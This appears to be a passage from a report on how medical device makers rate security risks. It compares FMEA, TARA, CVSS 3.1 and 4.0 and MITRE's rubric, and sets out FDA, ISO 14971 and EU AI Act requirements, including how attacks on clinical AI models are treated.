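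In *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*, Puder, Henle and Sax (2023) applied a car-industry security method to an operating table and connected the method to an FMEA. They write that medical device manufacturers commonly use FMEA for safety risks but that it is not designed for security risk analysis. The table has motorised joints and reports its position over a network to other equipment, such as an X-ray machine that moves around the patient. If the table reports the wrong height, it and the X-ray machine can collide and injure the patient.

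Puder and colleagues drew a data-flow diagram, checked it with STRIDE, and drew a tree of eight ways an attacker could make the table report a false position. They rated each path from 0 to 3 on the expertise, product knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment involved, with higher ratings for easier attacks. A path's feasibility is the sum of its ratings divided by 12, the maximum. One path, which requires physical access to the table's internal wiring, was rated 2, 1, 0 and 2, or 42%, because few people can enter an operating room. The two easiest paths reached 83%.

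This gives the team something other than a failure rate to debate, but the final scores do not distinguish between the threats. Puder and colleagues grouped some of the paths into three threats and rated the impact of each as severe. All three received a risk value of 5, the highest in their scheme, although one had medium feasibility and the other two had high feasibility.

The three rows of the accompanying FMEA cover position errors caused by the software misreading a message, someone setting the wrong reference position, or data corruption. Each can lead to the same collision as the attacks. Puder and colleagues did not rate these rows, so the study does not show how to weigh a fault against an attack.

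Accidental faults and attacks need different controls. A checksum, a short code sent with the data, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who changes the message can usually calculate a matching code. Puder and colleagues also propose a plausibility check, which would detect, for example, a reported position that stays the same while the motors are running. This can catch both faults and attacks, unless the attacker has learned to send plausible positions.

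### What FMEAs of clinical AI contain

Kisling and colleagues studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. It outlines tumours and organs on a scan (contouring), then produces a treatment plan for the clinic to review. They found 68 failure modes in its planning for cervical cancer. A later team found 290 in contouring and planning, 126 of which were specific to automation.

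Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, looked for failures that both earlier teams had missed. The group included three medical physicists, three software developers and quality assurance engineers. Its members used four language models to propose 190 failure modes and kept 79 after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. The experts then rated these by consensus without consulting the models' scores. The experts' mean RPN was 36, against 110 for the models, and the two rankings agreed little better than chance. These were the experts' five highest-ranked failures:

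| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip a quality check | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Staff silently leave responsibility to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the task of checking the contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| The AI's output is biased for certain ethnic groups | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| Users have the wrong permissions | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |

None of the ten highest-ranked failures is an attack. Nair and colleagues sorted all 79 failures into eight causes, such as software error, operator error and data transfer, and none of the eight is a deliberate act. The wrong permissions come closest to a security problem, since they could let someone approve a prescription without authority. But the team classified them as off-label use and gave them a detection rating of 2, which fits an innocent mistake better than misuse that someone is trying to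 hide.

In the similar Würzburg analysis, three radiation oncologists, four physicists and two radiation therapists worked through 111 failure modes, with another physicist as moderator. Meetings and scoring took about 100 hours of staff time. The highest-ranked failure, with an RPN of 102.4, was that the person adapting the plan did not know enough about the patient to choose the best contours. The next was an error in recording which treatment sessions had taken place. None of the 20 highest-ranked failures is an attack, although the first-year record lists a long software outage and an unexpected shutdown, either of which an attacker could also cause.

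*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) includes a simplified FMEA that covers a weakness attackers exploit, a model's lack of robustness. It gives a wrong prediction from a non-robust model a risk priority number (RPN) of 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, compared with 5 for a wrong prediction caused by a hardware failure. But the occurrence rating of 3 describes how often the model fails by accident, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail and use them at will.

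Attacks are rare in the wider radiotherapy literature too. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 62 published hazard analyses, three-quarters of which used FMEA, and only one of the 62 concerned an attack, which involved ransomware. Physicists took part in 92% of the studies and physicians in 75%, but the review has no separate category for security specialists. Some hospitals may have their IT departments assess attacks separately, so the absence of attacks from these tables does not prove that nobody considered them.

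## How does CVSS score a vulnerability, and can it express harm to a patient?

An FMEA team has to estimate how often a failure will happen, but it has no data on how often attacks happen. CVSS does not require this estimate. An analyst takes one known vulnerability, assumes that an attacker has already found it, and rates how easily the attacker could use it and what that would do to the system. The result measures severity. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), analysts should not use the Base score, the central part of CVSS, alone to assess risk.

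FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0 in November 2023. Its predecessor, version 3.1, still matters here because Elnawawy and colleagues' criticism and the main medical guidance both address the 3.x series.

### The Base score in version 3.1

The Base score describes the vulnerability, regardless of who uses the product. The analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics, and FIRST gives seven of them numerical weights.

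| Metric | What the analyst judges | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85; Adjacent (such as Bluetooth range) 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62; High 0.27 |
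| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much of each the attack destroys | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Scope | Whether the attack affects a component under a different security authority | No weight; it selects the formula |

Scope is Changed if, for example, a flaw in a cloud service stops a pump that has its own access controls. In that case the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5. When Scope is Unchanged, the formula is:

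combined impact = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

impact = 6.42 × combined impact

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

When Scope is Changed, the impact becomes 7.52 × (combined impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined impact − 0.02)¹⁵, and the analyst multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before rounding. If there is no impact, the score is 0. This avoids one of DREAD's problems, which is that it gives points to very easy attacks even if they are harmless.

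FIRST's working group based the CVSS weights on its own severity ratings, not on measurements of harm. It sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores matched those groups to within half a point.

CVSS gives confidentiality, integrity and availability the same weights, which suits medicine poorly. If an attacker can reach a system over the internet without a login or anyone's help, the Base score is 7.5 whether the attack reveals every record, falsifies every record or shuts the system down. Revealing the records is a serious breach of privacy, but falsifying them or shutting the system down could kill someone who depends on the system for insulin doses.

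An attack that damages only one of the three properties also can't reach the critical range, which starts at 9.0, because it scores at most 7.5, or 8.6 if Scope is Changed. The score falls further if the attacker has to be nearby. The same shutdown scores 6.5 from Bluetooth range and 4.6 if the attacker must touch the device, because FIRST assumes that fewer people are in a position to attack. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker would target anyone, but less so when the attacker has chosen one patient and can get close to them.

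### Adjusting the score for time and place

Two optional groups of metrics adjust the Base score. The Temporal group covers things that change over time, and it multiplies the Base score by three factors:

- Exploit Code Maturity runs from 0.91, when nobody has shown a working attack, to 1, when reliable attack tools are widely available.
- Remediation Level runs from 0.95, when the vendor has issued an official fix, to 1, when no fix exists.
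- Report Confidence runs from 0.92, when the cause is unknown, to 1, when someone has confirmed the flaw.

The temporal metrics can only lower a score, and together they lower it by about a fifth at most. An official patch reduces a 7.5 to 7.2, even if a hospital hasn't installed it. A device that can never be patched gets the same factor of 1 as one whose patch is due next week.

The Environmental group adapts the score to one organisation. The analyst can replace any Base value, for example if a firewall keeps outsiders away from the device. The analyst can also rate how much the organisation depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings, called security requirements, multiply the matching impact weights by 1.5 for High, 1 for Medium or 0.5 for Low. FIRST reserves High for a loss likely to be catastrophic for the organisation or for individuals associated with it.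 It gives employees and customers as examples of such individuals, but patients clearly fit too.

### The same outage in an insulin system and a web shop

Elnawawy and colleagues object that CVSS gives a loss of availability in a blood glucose system the same level as a similar incident in a web application. An outage in the glucose system could cause irreversible harm, while one in a web application may only annoy users or cost money.

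This is easy to test with the version 3.1 formula. Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet shut down a system completely, without a login or a user's help, but doesn't reveal or change any data. In CVSS notation this is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:H. The scores below are this report's own calculations, not figures from FIRST or Elnawawy and colleagues, and readers can reproduce them with the weights above.

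| Case | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score, either system | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.5 | High |
| Availability requirement High, as for the insulin system | 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.393 | 3.887 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Availability requirement Low, as for a small web shop | 6.42 × 0.28 = 1.798 | 3.887 | 5.7 | Medium |

The objection is therefore correct for Base scores but not for Environmental scores, where one extra setting puts the two outages 3.6 points apart.

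The correction is much weaker when the attacker can also read and change everything. The Base score is then 9.8, and a High availability requirement doesn't raise it, because version 3.1 caps the combined impact at 0.915 and three High impacts already produce almost exactly that value. Setting the requirement to Low for the web shop lowers the score only to 9.5.

The correction also depends on end users. FIRST notes that organisations typically publish only the Base metrics and leave users to add the Environmental ones. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only Base metrics and offers a calculator for adding the rest. Nobody appears to have measured how often hospitals add them.

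Adjusting a score need not take much work. FIRST recommends storing the security requirements in the database where an organisation tracks its equipment, so that software can combine them with vulnerability scan results. A hospital could record the requirements for its infusion pumps once and get adjusted scores for every later flaw. A patient with a glucose monitor and a phone app has no such database and no analyst, so at home the Base score is probably the only one anybody will see.

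### What changed in version 4.0

CVSS 4.0 scores vulnerabilities with a look-up table instead of a formula with fixed weights. The metrics that affect the score can combine in about 15 million ways, which FIRST grouped into 270 sets. FIRST asked experts which sets were more severe and ranked them with Elo, the method used to rank chess players by their results. Five members of the working group then marked where low, medium, high and critical severity should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. The table gives each set a score, and small deductions separate the combinations within it.

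Version 4.0 also changed several metrics. In version 3.1, High Attack Complexity could mean either that the attacker had to defeat a security mechanism or that the attacker had to keep trying until the timing was right. These differ greatly in difficulty but lowered the score equally. In version 4.0, Attack Complexity covers only security mechanisms, and a new metric, Attack Requirements, covers other conditions the attack depends on. For example, having to get between a monitor and a phone to alter their traffic counts as an Attack Requirement.

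The Temporal group became the Threat group, which has only one metric, Exploit Maturity. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported, and the default is Attacked, the worst case. FIRST dropped Remediation Level and Report Confidence, so whether a patch exists no longer affects the score.

Scope also disappeared, and the analyst now rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack affects. This suits connected medical systems better. If a flaw makes a glucose monitor send false readings to another company's app, the analyst can record a loss of integrity in both the monitor and the app. But the monitor's manufacturer has to know what its customers connect to it. If a component serves only one product, FIRST treats the two as a single system, as with a smart speaker and the database behind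 it.

FIRST's guidance also covers attacks that chain several vulnerabilities. If exploiting one flaw gives the attacker the access needed for the next, the analyst may score the chain with the easier access conditions and the worse consequences. This rule only partly covers Elnawawy and colleagues' example of the glucose meter and the phone, because the phone's data make false readings more plausible but don't give the attacker access to the meter. No CVSS metric measures that added plausibility.

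### An injured patient in version 4.0

Version 2 of CVSS could express human harm through an Environmental metric called Collateral Damage Potential, described in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a US government report. Version 3.1 has no such metric. Version 4.0 covers human harm again, in two places outside the Base score.

A patient doesn't count as an affected system in the CVSS Base score. FIRST gives the example of a flaw that crashes a web server and calls the effect on users "secondary". Because users are not part of a subsequent system, the analyst records no subsequent impact. The analyst would also record none for a crashed prediction service, unless the crash disabled another system such as a pump.

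The hospital can change this in the Environmental group. If a loss of integrity or availability could predictably injure someone, the hospital can rate the subsequent impact as Safety, a value above High. CVSS 4.0 sorts subsequent impacts into three levels, and only Safety reaches the top one, so this rating moves an outage with no other subsequent impact from the lowest level to the highest.

The threshold for Safety comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The standard has four categories of harm: minor injuries, major injuries to one or more people, one death, and several deaths. CVSS gives the last three the same Safety value. It can therefore express that an attack could seriously hurt a patient, but not whether the patient would recover or how many others would be hurt.

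The manufacturer can report a safety consequence only in the new Supplemental group, whose six metrics are optional and never affect the score. FIRST warns that a missing Safety value does not mean that a flaw is safe.

| Supplemental metric | Values | What it could mean for a diabetes system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Present, Negligible | Whether the flaw could cause more than minor injuries |
| Automatable | Yes, No | Whether attackers could automate every step against many patients' apps |
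| Recovery | Automatic, User, Irrecoverable | Whether the service restarts by itself after an attack |
| Value Density | Diffuse, Concentrated | Whether one attack reaches a single phone or the central server |
| Vulnerability Response Effort | Low, Moderate, High | Whether a changed setting is enough or someone has to replace the device |
| Provider Urgency | Red, Amber, Green, Clear | How urgent the manufacturer considers the flaw |

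These metrics cover several things a hospital would want to know. Automatable and Value Density roughly correspond to the number of affected users, and Vulnerability Response Effort roughly corresponds to ease of mitigation. Recovery is easy to misread in a clinical setting because it describes the service rather than the patient. A prediction service that restarts within a minute counts as Automatic, even if a patient has already received the wrong dose.

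Under this division of work, the hospital can change the score if it has staff to do so, but the manufacturer can't, even though it usually knows best how its device could injure someone. In the document that introduces the Safety values, FIRST still lists "life or property threatened" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. Presumably FIRST means that CVSS can record a danger to life, but each organisation has to decide how much weight to give it.

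Version 4.0 addresses Elnawawy and colleagues' objection by setting the security requirements to High by default, so changing them can only lower a score. An insulin system and a web shop still start with the same Base score for the same outage. The insulin system now keeps the worst-case score by default, while whoever scores the web shop has to enter a lower requirement to reduce its score.

One change in version 4.0 does not favour medicine. The standard now also sorts the impact on the vulnerable system itself into three levels, and the top level requires a total loss of both confidentiality and integrity. A flaw that lets an attacker read and change everything therefore ranks one level above a flaw that lets an attacker change everything and switch the system off without reading anything. For an insulin pump, the second flaw is surely more dangerous.

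### MITRE's rubric for medical devices

When CVSS version 3.1 appeared, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in health care and industrial systems had complained for years about misleading CVSS scores in their fields. The FDA contracted MITRE to address this, which led to a guide, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019). A working group of manufacturers, hospitals, security and safety experts, and the FDA helped develop it.

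MITRE argues that CVSS was made for corporate IT systems and does not adequately reflect clinical settings or possible harm to patients. MITRE's rubric keeps the CVSS metrics but guides the analyst to each value with structured questions, flow diagrams and examples from medical devices. It is meant to help two people who assess the same flaw choose the same value for the same reasons. Analysts can do the scoring with spreadsheets or online calculators.

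According to the vendor Censinet, the questions separate kinds of data that CVSS treats alike: health records, other personal data, and data used for diagnosis, for therapy and for clinical workflow. Changing a patient's postal address and changing a patient's dose are both losses of integrity, but an analyst who has to say which kind of data is affected is less likely to rate them the same. Censinet also lists a separate rating for the potential impact on patient safety.

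The rubric seems to change severity ratings. Censinet reports that half of the ratings in pilot studies differed from the original ones, and that experts thought the new ratings were closer to the true severity. However, a vendor's summary is weak evidence, and experts who expect ratings to reflect patient safety will naturally prefer a method that considers it.

In October 2020 the FDA qualified the rubric as a Medical Device Development Tool. According to SecurityWeek, the FDA qualifies a tool only if it agrees that the tool gives scientifically plausible measurements and works as intended for a stated purpose. The evidence for the rubric came from two series of pilots, the first with two infusion pump manufacturers.

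The FDA qualified the rubric for urgent disclosures of vulnerabilities in devices already on the market, which leaves out the design stage, when a manufacturer could still change the device cheaply. The FDA also required anyone who publishes a rubric score to publish the chosen metric values with it.

The FDA's 2020 qualification of MITRE's rubric also applies to CVSS version 3.0. The rubric dates from September 2019, four years before version 4.0, so it does not cover that version's Attack Requirements, separate impacts on subsequent systems or Safety values. A later edition recorded the FDA's decision but did not change the rubric. A manufacturer that moves to version 4.0 gains official safety values but cannot rely on the 2020 qualification for its scores.

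### Why a weakness in a trained model fits badly

CVSS works best for a flaw that someone can locate and repair. CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, usually lists such a flaw and names the affected product. Scanning software then finds the product on a hospital's network, and the hospital looks up the score and installs the patch.

A clinical model that gives wrong predictions for slightly altered inputs often has no CVE entry, no faulty line of code and no patch. The weakness lies in what the model learned, which is spread over a great many numerical parameters. The manufacturer may have to retrain and retest the model, and the new version may have a similar weakness. Responsibility for the flaw is also hard to assign. The published attacks that Elnawawy and colleagues collected concern similar algorithms rather than the devices, so they don't provide a clear basis for a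 CVE entry.

A weakness without an entry does not appear in a scan. A Bluetooth flaw that lets an attacker alter glucose readings can have an entry and a score, while the model's tendency to accept the altered readings has neither. A hospital that patches by score will fix the Bluetooth flaw, but the model will still accept false readings that arrive by another route.

An analyst who scores the model anyway will have trouble with the impact metrics. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, point out that attacks on language models often target the model's decisions and may cause no data breach or outage. They applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 such attacks and found little variation in the scores. They assigned the scores themselves because nobody had yet assessed these attacks.

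The same difficulty affects a model that predicts blood glucose. An attacker who holds a source of interference near the sensor can feed the model a false value without breaking into it or altering its files, and the model processes that value as designed. One analyst might rate the loss of integrity as None, another as Low, and a third as High because the output can no longer be trusted. For an attack over the internet that needs no login or help from a user, these ratings give CVSS 3.1 scores of 0, 5.3 and 7.5. FIRST's definitions allow a rating of High even for a limited change if it has a direct and serious consequence for the affected component, but the patient is not part of that component.

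The exploitability metrics also omit much of what makes an attack on a model difficult. An attacker who has a copy of the model can usually compute a misleading input directly, while one who can only send queries may need thousands of attempts. CVSS assumes the attacker already has advanced knowledge of the target, and version 4.0 excludes the time and number of attempts from Attack Complexity. The two attacks could therefore get the same score. An analyst might argue that Attack Complexity should be High because the attacker must first steal the model's secret parameters, but FIRST's examples of such secrets are things like encryption keys.

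Under FIRST's rules for software libraries, an analyst scores the library on a reasonable worst-case assumption about its use, and each manufacturer then scores it again for its own product. A pre-trained model that several companies build into their devices could be scored similarly, since a fault in it might be harmless in a tool that sorts appointments and dangerous in one that recommends doses. Someone would still have to define the weakness precisely enough to give it a first score.

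The other route is to add metrics. Efforts in 2025 and 2026 to score AI vulnerabilities include the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. FIRST allows extensions of CVSS for particular fields, including health care, if they leave the existing metrics and formulas unchanged and put their own metrics in a new group. Any new score must adjust the CVSS score and stay between 0 and 10. An extension for clinical models could add the number of queries an attacker needs, or whether a clinician checks the output. But it would adjust a CVSS score that already depends on how the analyst classified the model's wrong answer. If that score is 0, the entire new score has to come from the added metrics.

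## Which risk factors do medical device rules require?

US and EU rules require manufacturers to manage risk, but not to use STRIDE, DREAD, FMEA or CVSS. The standards and guidance that describe risk management centre on two factors. For accidents, these are the severity and probability of harm. For attacks, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead of probability. Most other factors appear as features to build into the device, without a rating.

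### Severity and probability in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the safety risks of medical devices (current edition 2019), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines risk in the same way.

The manufacturer traces how a hazard could lead to a hazardous situation, and how that situation could lead to harm. An annex to the standard splits the probability accordingly:

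probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. Suppose a glucose sensor drifts and shows a falsely high value on one day in 1,000, and one such day in 50 ends in a harmful dose of insulin. The probability of harm is then one in 50,000 per day of use. (These figures are invented.)

Detectability has no term of its own in this definition, but it affects P2. If an alarm lets patients catch nine out of ten of the harmful doses in time, P2 falls from one in 50 to one in 500, and the probability of harm falls to one in 500,000. FMEA gives detection its own rating, so its risk priority number is not a risk in the sense of ISO 14971. The standard's result is useful because it is in real units, but anyone who sees only the final probability cannot tell how much of the safety depends on somebody noticing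 the error. An attacker who chooses plausible readings could remove most of that protection, so a P2 estimated from drifting sensors would be too low for such an attack.

P1 is as hard to estimate for an attack as FMEA's occurrence rating. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and base its decisions on those.

### How a security risk becomes a safety risk

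The FDA's current guidance on the security of new devices, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment. The two cover different harms. A stolen patient database belongs in the security assessment even if nobody is physically hurt, while the safety assessment includes problems that no attacker caused, such as a worn-out pump motor. A falsified glucose reading belongs in both.

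Two documents from AAMI, the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, explain how to connect them. TIR57, from 2016, describes a security process that runs alongside the safety process, with links in both directions. SW96, from 2023, is a standard that sets specific requirements for managing security risks over the whole life of a device, within the framework of ISO 14971. For the falsified reading, the process runs roughly as follows:

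1. The security team identifies the vulnerability, for example a Bluetooth flaw, and judges how an attacker could use it.
2. Because the result could injure a patient, the team passes the risk to the safety process, where it becomes one more possible cause of a wrong dose.
3. The safety team judges the severity of the harm, using clinical knowledge that security engineers may not have.
4. Each team checks the other's proposed controls for new risks. A password on an infusion pump keeps strangers out, but it can also delay a nurse in an emergency.

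The handover in the second step is awkward because the security team has judged exploitability, while the safety team works with probability. The FDA asks manufacturers to submit their method for transferring security risks to the safety assessment, along with their scoring methods and criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not prescribe how to convert exploitability into probability. One manufacturer might treat an easily exploited flaw as certain to be used, while another calls the same attack "occasional", so they would assign different safety risks to the same flaw.

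### Why the FDA asks for exploitability

The FDA issued its current guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, some of the changes were made to match the agency's new quality system rule. The guidance is not binding, but since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required security information in most marketing applications for "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

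The FDA argues that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It therefore tells manufacturers to concentrate on the exploitability of vulnerabilities in a device or the system around it. Exploitability is easier to support with evidence, because a tester can try to break into a pump and an analyst can check whether anyone has published a working attack. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of more than 966 medical devices that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of them with public exploits.

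Exploitability is only part of likelihood because it leaves out whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. Two pacemakers with the same flaw are equally exploitable, even if one belongs to a head of state. It is mostly reasonable for a manufacturer to leave motive out, because it cannot know who its future patients will be or who might want to hurt them, but a hospital comparing its own devices may know more.

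Exploitability also changes over the years a device is in use. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. If a penetration tester has exploited a flaw, the manufacturer should expect attackers to exploit it more easily as the device ages. The device should not contain any flaw listed in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already use.

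As an example of a pessimistic assumption, the guidance recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile, with an adversary who can alter, drop and replay data. A team that accepts this cannot give a network attack a low rating just because the attacker would first have to get past the hospital's firewall.

### Exploitability against patient harm after the device is on sale

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) still applies to flaws found after a device is on the market. The manufacturer rates the exploitability of the flaw and the severity of the possible harm to patients, then compares the two on a chart. The guidance includes an example severity scale with five levels. The right-hand column below adds illustrations from a diabetes system.

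| Severity | Harm to the patient | Possible illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | An extra finger-prick test |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment | Mild low blood sugar, corrected with a sweet drink |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment | An overdose treated in hospital |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | Brain damage after a severe overdose |
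| Catastrophic | Death | A fatal overdose |

A flaw that is hard to exploit and could cause only negligible harm is a "controlled" risk, and one that is easy to exploit and could kill is "uncontrolled". The chart has no sharp border between these extremes, but the manufacturer still has to choose one label.

This avoids the problem that averaging causes in DREAD, where a small number of victims lowers the score. An attack that can kill one patient gets the highest severity. But the chart has no axis for the number of patients, so an attack that could kill thousands gets the same severity.

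The guidance suggests CVSS version 3.0 as one possible tool for rating the exploitability axis (MITRE later wrote its medical rubric for this version). The CVSS metrics it lists include the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a manufacturer that uses a complete CVSS score for this axis counts some of the consequences as exploitability. An easy attack could then look hard to exploit because its technical effect is small, even if that effect is a changed insulin dose. Using only the metrics for access and difficulty would keep the axes separate.

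The FDA expects a manufacturer to tell its customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and to distribute a fix within 60. A manufacturer that meets these deadlines can avoid filing a formal report with the agency if the flaw has caused no known deaths or serious adverse events and the company belongs to an organisation for sharing security information. Sixty days may be enough to patch a Bluetooth flaw, but retraining and retesting a clinical model could easily take longer. The manufacturer would then need an interim measure, such as having a clinician confirm every dose.

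The FDA's definition of patient harm in this guidance excludes the loss of confidential information. The severity scale therefore does not cover a membership inference attack that reveals a person's diagnosis, although the manufacturer may have duties under privacy law.

### Factors that appear as design requirements

"Secure and timely updatability and patchability" is one of the FDA's five security objectives for a device, although the FDA does not ask manufacturers to score ease of mitigation. The other objectives are authenticity (which includes integrity), authorization, availability and confidentiality. Manufacturers should also explain how they would update or replace third-party software if its supplier stopped supporting it. A team therefore has to consider mitigation before it knows of any particular flaw.

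The recommended controls address detectability through event detection and logging. These help a security team find an intruder, but a record of an unusual login will not necessarily show a clinician that a prediction is wrong. The "multi-patient harm view" addresses the number of affected users. In this part of the design documentation, the manufacturer shows how the system withstands attacks that could hurt many patients at once. Reproducibility has no clear counterpart in the rules.

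The guidance also goes some way towards the whole-system analysis that Elnawawy and colleagues wanted. They criticised the FDA's 2014 guidance for concentrating on communication between devices and IT networks, which left out attacks such as electromagnetic interference on a glucose meter. The FDA now applies its recommendations to devices without a network connection and tells manufacturers to assess each device together with the hospital networks, other devices and update servers around it. A thermometer that works alone needs little security documentation, but one that controls a treatment automatically needs much more. The objection about interference may still hold in part, because the FDA lists electromagnetic compatibility as a separate subject from cybersecurity. A manufacturer could therefore test its meter against accidental interference without considering deliberate interference.

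Chase and colleagues point out that nobody regulates cloud providers as part of the medical device system. They suggest that manufacturers use their purchasing controls, which the quality system rule already requires, to make these providers prepare contingency plans.

### Poisoning, evasion and model theft in the FDA's AI draft

The FDA's general guidance covers devices with AI but does not go through the attacks on a trained model one by one. The agency's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025 and marked "not for implementation", does. The FDA had still not published the final version in October 2026, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, described the text as a draft on 22 October. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit.

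The law firm Faegre Drinker lists seven risks that makers of cyber devices should address under the FDA's draft guidance. Four are attacks: data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage, and model inversion or theft (inferring details from a model or copying it). The other three are model bias, performance drift and overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new patients. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), an attacker can cause bias by manipulating the training data, and drift by changing the kind of data the model receives.

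Overfitting, bias and drift also occur without an attacker, so a manufacturer's safety assessment may already cover them. The draft lists threats and defences but has no scale for rating them. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the defences include checks that reveal changes to the training data, training on deliberately misleading inputs, and continuous monitoring of the model's performance.

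Some of the draft's general advice on describing and testing models would also help a security analyst. The FDA wants manufacturers to describe how the device checks the quality of its input data, which could reveal whether implausible glucose readings reach the model. It also wants them to say where a pre-trained model came from and what data its developers used, which could reveal whether poisoned data might have entered before the manufacturer was involved. The agency asks for results by patient subgroup too, since a model can perform well on average but poorly in one group. But these tests measure accuracy on genuine data, and a model can do well on them and still fail on inputs designed to cause errors.

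FDA reviews already draw on the draft, although it is not final. Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm attributes the increase to the draft and to AAMI's CR515, a 2025 report that the FDA recognises. CR515 adds 15 threats specific to machine learning to the process in SW96 and ties the assessment of each risk to patient safety.

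For devices that use generative AI, the FDA is considering a different pair of factors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA paper from August that proposes one axis for what the device does, from giving information to acting on its own, and another for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The second axis is close to damage. The first partly resembles detectability, because a clinician who supervises a device continuously has a chance to stop a mistake. Neither axis covers how hard it would be for an attacker to cause the wrong output. The FDA paper is a discussion paper and does not commit the agency to anything.

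### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU has put attacks on models into binding law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

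- data poisoning;
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning);
- model evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The words "prevent, detect, respond" in Article 15 cover detectability and ease of mitigation as duties, as the FDA's design objectives do. Article 15 contains no formula for ranking attacks. The choice of measures depends on the circumstances and the risks, so a manufacturer still needs a way to judge which attacks matter most.

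An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The duty does not apply to such devices yet. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, including medical devices. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to include information security in their risk management and to protect devices against unauthorised access, but it does not mention poisoning or evasion.

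### What manufacturers disclose

The public can see little of how manufacturers carry out these analyses. Elnawawy and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries and found that over 80% of manufacturers either gave no information about their security assessment or used methods the researchers considered inadequate. Another 5% used proprietary methods, which outsiders cannot judge, and 12% used existing techniques. The researchers do not report how many manufacturers these percentages cover. They also considered the existing techniques insufficient, so the boundary between the first and last groups is unclear.

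No security guideline was found for 11 of the 20 listed devices. Four summaries referred to the FDA's 2014 guidance for the security assessment, and one cited ISO 14971 together with a standard for software development. That last summary shows that the manufacturer managed safety risks, but it contains little information about attacks.

By April 2025, the same research group found missing or inadequate information for over 65% of devices. The earlier figure counted manufacturers, so the difference of 15 percentage points doesn't by itself show improvement. A single company with many well-documented devices could lower the device figure without any change at its competitors. Better evidence of progress comes from Mitra and colleagues, who found that recent summaries mention security assessments more and more often.

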